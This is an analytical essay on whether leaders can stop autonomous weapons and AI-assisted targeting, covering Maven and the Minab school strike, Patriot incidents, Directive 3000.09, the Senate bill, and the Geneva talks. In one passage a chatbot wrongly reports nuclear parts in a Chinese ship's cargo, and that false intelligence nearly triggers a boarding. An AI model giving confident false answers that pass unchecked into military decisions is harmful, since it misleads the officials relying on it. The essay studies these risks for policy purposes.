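Drones that search for targets without a pilot are rarer. *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (AFP, in Gulf News, 2026) says that autonomous weapons are not yet widely used, but that analysts have noted Russia deploying them in Ukraine and the United States deploying them in Iran. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and choose targets by itself. The Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia had no link to an operator, so no one could supervise it after launch.

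After such an accident, a government can still ground every other drone of that type. No public evidence shows that Russia or Ukraine has done so because a drone chose the wrong target. This may be partly because enemy civilian deaths put less pressure on a government than the deaths of its own pilots. Both sides also lose so many drones to jamming and bad weather that one more failure may not stand out.

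Vladimir Putin once stopped drones in flight, if his defence ministry's account is true. In March 2025, after a phone call with Trump, he ordered a halt to attacks on Ukrainian energy sites. The ministry said seven Russian drones were already flying toward such sites, and that Russian air defences shot down six and a fighter jet shot down the seventh. Ukraine said Russian drones attacked that night anyway and hit the power supply for its railways.

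The ministry had an obvious reason to tell this story, since it made Putin look sincere to Washington. Drones of this type usually fly to coordinates that people have set, so even if the story is accurate, Putin was probably not overruling a machine's choice of target. But the story does suggest that a government that can't send its own weapon a stop command has a crude substitute. It can shoot the weapon down, provided that the weapon is still within range of its air defences and their operators know where to look.

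### Maven and the school at Minab

The United States used AI to select targets on a large scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sources, identifies priority targets and helps choose the weapons to use on them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, which was part of the system, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That is an average of one every 86 seconds over 24 hours, though people could have checked many of the sites before the war.

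On that first morning, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, though other counts are higher.

The school had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. A wall had separated them for about a decade, but a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as military. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019 but that the note never reached the people planning the strike. According to a letter to the defense secretary published by Senator Tim Kaine's office, the military nevertheless kept revalidating the school as a target. The case closely resembles the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which happened long before Maven existed and also involved outdated information and an unheeded warning.

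It remains unclear how much AI contributed to the school strike in Minab, Iran. In March, former military officials blamed people rather than AI in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, took a similar view. He told reporters in an article carried by Air Force Times that the missile had almost certainly flown to the coordinates it was given. But in October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, outdated images and an overreliance on AI.

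These explanations are compatible. People could have left the wrong entry in the database, and planners could then have trusted a list that looked as if someone had checked it. Until the Pentagon publishes the investigation, nobody outside it can tell whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. The known facts don't suggest that an autonomous weapon chose the school, and Maven was making recommendations to people who could have rejected the target.

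The U.S. military had evidence almost immediately that it was responsible for the strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). ProPublica reports that on 7 March Trump told reporters the attack was "done by Iran", while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it was under investigation. By June, Trump was saying that mistakes happen in war and that nobody had done it on purpose. Independent investigators had given Central Command their findings in April, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be published until after the November elections at the earliest.

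No public account describes Trump or Hegseth pausing Maven, and the Pentagon expanded it. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg pressed ahead with an order for every service to adopt the system by September 2026. The reported reasoning was that targeting in the Iran campaign, even counting Minab, was better than it would have been without Maven. This is thin sourcing for such an important decision, but the account fits what the Pentagon did.

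The reasoning could be correct about each strike, and more people could still die overall. As an invented example, suppose AI cuts the share of mistaken strikes from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 but lets the military hit 1,000 targets a day instead of 300. Mistaken strikes would then rise from 0.6 a day to 1. Semafor raises the same concern about volume and warns that people may judge deaths from automation more harshly even if automation proves safer overall.

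### A boarding called off

Officials did catch another AI error during the same war. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo, and it wrongly answered that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the intelligence and halted the operation.

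One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war", though that is one person's opinion and China might have only protested. The intelligence report was in the usual format, which apparently hid AI's part in it, and the mission stopped only because someone went back to the underlying evidence. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) also says officials called off the mission, and neither account mentions a decision by Trump.

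People were going to carry out this operation, so halting it did not require a way to send a stop command to a machine. That would have been necessary if an autonomous boat had been sent to disable the ship based on the same report.

### Who stepped in, and when

| Case | The machine's part | Who stepped in | What they stopped | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Gave a false warning | The duty officer | A false report to the leadership | Within minutes, before any harm |
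| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Tracked an airliner correctly | Nobody | Nothing | Never |
| Patriot, after the Tornado | Misidentified an aircraft | Commanders | Automatic firing, but only in part | Within 11 days |
| Patriot, after the F/A-18 | Fired at a false track | The Air Force | Nearly all use of the weapon | After three deaths in two shootdowns |
| Russian drones, 2025 (Russia's account) | Flew towards set targets | Putin | Seven drones in flight | After a call with Trump |
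| Minab, 2026 | Helped choose targets | Nobody, on the public record | Nothing | Not in the nine months since |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Misidentified a cargo | Military officials | One mission | Before any harm |

No supervisor in these cases stopped an automated weapon during a mistaken engagement. Officials stopped one mission based on a machine's bad recommendation, and commanders withdrew Patriot for the rest of a campaign after it killed people on their own side. Putin is the only head of government in the table who stepped in, and his reason was diplomatic. In the two cases where the attack killed an enemy's civilians, the president at the time defended or excused it.

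That pattern rests on very few cases, and accidents are overrepresented among them. A shootdown usually leads to an inquiry, but when an operator rejects a false target, the pilot may never hear about it. Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s, and the Chinese ship incident became public only when four anonymous sources spoke to CNN months later. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, none of which ended in a shootdown.

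In 2003, Patriot crews operated amid 41,000 friendly flights, and the Defense Science Board says the coalition's system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly. There may therefore have been many false alarms, and operators probably dismissed some that would otherwise have led to a launch. There is no public count of those, so nobody can say whether the two aircraft the crews hit were a large or small share of the mistakes they had a chance to stop.

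## What governments have promised about human control

Laws and declarations are some evidence of what leaders want to be able to do with autonomous weapons. They are weaker evidence of what a leader would do in a war, because a promise requires little sacrifice until someone has to keep it. A promise is more informative when a government sacrifices something for it, for example by accepting a less capable weapon so that the government can still stop it.

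### The duties in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also sets several more specific duties:

- Testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete each engagement within the time, the area and the other limits that its commander and operator intended.
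- A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.
- The controls must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. They must also report the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The protection against tampering and hacking must match the harm that an unintended engagement could do.

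The duty about controls addresses the kind of confusion that led to the death of a Navy pilot in 2003, when an officer ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" without realising that one would fire.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required a weapon to end an engagement or ask an operator only if it couldn't finish within a time limit. Under the 2023 version, a drone that can't finish its attack inside the intended area must also stop or ask, even if it has time left. The department softened the testing rule in the same revision. Paul Scharre, in notes on the new text published by CNAS (2023), points out that the old version required testing to "ensure" that a weapon would behave this way. The new wording is more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war, but it also gives officials more room to approve a weapon they have doubts about.

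The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber weapons, although cyberattacks are where two automated systems could most easily escalate a conflict within seconds. It doesn't apply to mines either, and the US Navy classes the CAPTOR torpedo as a mine. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has been actively involved in armed drone operations.

A congressional watchdog reported in October that some of the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't closely follow the department's guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

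On 5 June 2026 the White House gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department doesn't appear to have published a new version.

### Disengage or deactivate

The directive also includes five principles for military AI that the department adopted in 2020. One of them, "governable", requires designers to provide the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

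The United States promoted a similar idea abroad in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. The declaration isn't legally binding and is looser than the directive. It calls on states to adopt appropriate safeguards against failures, but mentions disengaging or deactivating a misbehaving system only as an example of a possible response.

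Neither text settles who must be able to stop the weapon. Software that detects its own fault and shuts itself down would arguably satisfy both, even if no person could reach the weapon by radio.

Both texts also tie the ability to stop a weapon to unintended behaviour, which leaves out some of the cases that matter most to a head of government. In Leys's invented war in the South China Sea, the submersible that sinks a Chinese cruiser after the ceasefire is doing what its designers intended. A switch meant for malfunctions would usually work here too. But a designer could satisfy the wording with automatic fault detection alone, which would not help a president who has just agreed to a truce.

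### Building a switch and using it

The directive and the declaration contain a duty to build a stop function but no duty to use it. The law of war comes closer to requiring its use. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers a similar rule binding on every state. An operator who sees a drone diving towards a school and has a working abort button therefore has a legal duty to press it.

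This duty covers only unlawful attacks. A strike on an enemy barracks can be lawful and still bring a nuclear-armed ally into the war, and Article 57 doesn't oblige a president to call it off. The duty also depends on somebody noticing the mistake. If a drone has no link to its operator, the mistake may go unnoticed until the drone explodes.

The rules on stop functions mostly address operators and commanders. The directive assigns no duties to the president, who can order a halt as commander in chief but may not hear of the problem in time. Of the four conditions for a successful intervention, the directive does the most to secure the last, that the weapon complies. It does little to ensure that the leader learns of the problem and nothing to make the leader more willing to act.

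### Blame for a mistaken override

People with the power and duty to stop a weapon may still worry about being wrong. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp, considers what should happen when a person overrides an autonomous weapon. Jensen and Sharp expect automation bias to make people hesitate, especially as the machines improve. They therefore want armed forces to keep telling their personnel that overriding the machine is sometimes right.

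Jensen and Sharp also want a way to punish wrongful overrides. They would hold someone responsible for preventing a weapon from working properly or making it do something unlawful. But they would not punish anyone for an override that was justifiable in the circumstances, however badly it turned out.

That exception is fair, but the operator has to act before knowing whether an inquiry will accept the justification, so the threat of punishment could add to the hesitation that Jensen and Sharp want to overcome.

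Suppose a commander believes an attack has probability *p* of being a mistake, and would receive blame *A* for letting a mistaken attack continue or *B* for stopping a sound one. A commander who cares only about avoiding blame will stop the attack if *pA* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently if *p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*). With the payoffs used earlier for a stop channel (+10 for a sound mission and −20 for one that has gone wrong), the country is better off stopping the attack whenever *p* is above one third.

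| Invented figures | *A* | *B* | The commander stops if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| People mostly blame the machine for mistaken attacks | 2 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Inquiries also excuse three in four wrong overrides | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Commanders also answer for failing to stop | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |

In the first case, a commander would let an attack continue despite a 70% chance that it was a mistake. Excusing most honest errors brings the commander's threshold much closer to the country's, but the two match only when the commander also faces consequences for failing to stop a mistaken attack. Those consequences would be hard to impose fairly, because an officer with 20 seconds to check a target can't reasonably be held responsible for everything a longer look would have revealed.

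Jensen and Sharp also argue that commanders who can't turn a weapon off can't be held responsible when it goes wrong. This is reasonable as a legal argument, but it could give a cautious officer a reason to prefer a weapon that can't be turned off. Deveraux avoids this problem by holding commanders accountable for the missions they authorise, so an officer is still responsible for launching a weapon that nobody can recall.

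### A legal minimum or a commander's judgement

The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security notes that the United States told the UN in 2016 that it had left the phrase flexible on purpose, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The department can also rewrite its directive without asking Congress. Human Rights Watch wants the United States to pass a law, which would be harder to change and which an officer could cite when a superior wanted less human supervision.

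In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on human control of autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the weapons would have to allow human supervision, include methods for "intervention or termination", and have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control. They would also have to send their controllers adequate data and keep records of how they chose targets. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force.

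The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it is not hostile to autonomous weapons. It would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds. It is also not the final text. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a version negotiated with the House on 8 December, and such negotiations often change or remove a committee's provisions.

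Deveraux makes the military case against fixed rules, arguing that the Pentagon shouldn't fixate on what an operator can do after launch, because most of the human judgement comes before it. Deveraux would allow some general restrictions, such as on types of target, but would leave most to a checklist that commanders complete for each mission. The monograph also points out that the United States has long used mines and missile defences that can kill without direct human supervision. If the law required an operator to be able to intervene at every moment, armed forces couldn't use autonomous weapons in heavily jammed areas, where they most want them.

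This is a good argument against requiring a live link on every weapon, but a much weaker one against requiring some way for every weapon to stop, because a timer works without a radio. A law could let designers choose between a working link and an expiry time short enough for the mission. The Senate committee's phrase "intervention or termination" might allow that, but its demands for supervision and manual control would be harder to meet with a timer alone.

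Both sides support keeping records. The committee's draft would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and Deveraux suggests a database like the one the department uses for aviation accidents. Either could begin to show how many mistakes operators catch before anyone is hurt, a figure that is now missing.

### Who may demand human control

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out, partly over whether the military could use the company's language model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to allow this, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Both could agree that people should control weapons and still disagree about who had the right to require that control.

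In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House largely took the Pentagon's side. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or prevent them from using it. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though it allows waivers. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that many people see this as a response to the dispute with Anthropic, and notes that the memorandum makes the military chain of command accountable for how it uses AI.

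The government has a reasonable case. Voters didn't choose Anthropic's managers, and an army can't plan a campaign around a supplier that might withdraw its software halfway through. A company's off switch also gives an enemy another set of codes to steal. But no American law yet sets a minimum of human control over conventional autonomous weapons, so contract terms were among the few limits that the Pentagon couldn't change alone.

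These provisions don't stop a president from halting a weapon, and they could make an order to halt more reliable by keeping outsiders away from the controls. But they mostly address the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, meaning that the system works when the government wants it to. They also remove one group of people who could refuse to take part.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of a more cautious approach to AI. The requirement to review the weapons directive every year fits that reading. But the memorandum's first aim is to speed up adoption, and it states that earlier administrations slowed it with "undue bureaucracy".

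### Promises about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, President Biden and President Xi Jinping personally affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement defined no terms and included no way to check compliance.

Leaders gave up little by promising to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, because few would want to hand that decision to a machine anyway. The promise could slightly weaken a leader's future bluff about having automated a nuclear threat, since an opponent could cite it as a reason not to believe the bluff. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it wouldn't help a president trying to stop a drone swarm.

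In section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. An American "dead hand" of the kind Lowther and McGiffin proposed would be hard to reconcile with this policy if the machine carried out the president's advance decision by itself. However, section 1638 is a statement of policy and has no penalties.

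A framework issued with the Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* in October 2024 required agencies to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decisions to "initiate or terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. Termination here covers orders such as one to launch no more weapons, not the recall of missiles already in flight. Its inclusion matters because a president may need to end a nuclear exchange quickly, and a machine that could end one by itself might do so after a false or forged signal.

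Trump's memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include that framework. It also called for a classified annex, so a replacement could exist without the public knowing. Section 1638 is still law, because a president can't repeal a statute by memorandum. The Senate committee's draft would go further and ban the use of AI for any decision to "initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon, but it does not mention decisions to stop a launch or detonation.

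### The Geneva conference

The widest attempt at a common rule has been through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. Their experts' 2025 working draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Control" is potentially stronger than the Pentagon's "judgment", because a commander can exercise judgement once, before launch, while control suggests that someone can still intervene afterwards.

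At the review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the law of war already covers these weapons. Most participating governments disagreed, arguing that the law was not written with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

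The conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. Governments will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. If governments still need consensus in 2028, the United States or Russia could block a binding text again.

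American and Russian leaders may oppose a treaty and still want weapons they can stop. The Pentagon already requires a way to deactivate its own systems, and a government can value that ability while refusing to let others dictate how it works. But a government that might want to threaten an opponent with an automated response has an extra reason to avoid a treaty requiring a human override, because the opponent would have more reason to expect the leader to stop the response.

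A binding rule would also be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but to check a stop function they would need the software and radio codes that governments keep secret. Even a successful test would show only that the stop function worked that day, since the owner could change the software after the inspectors left.
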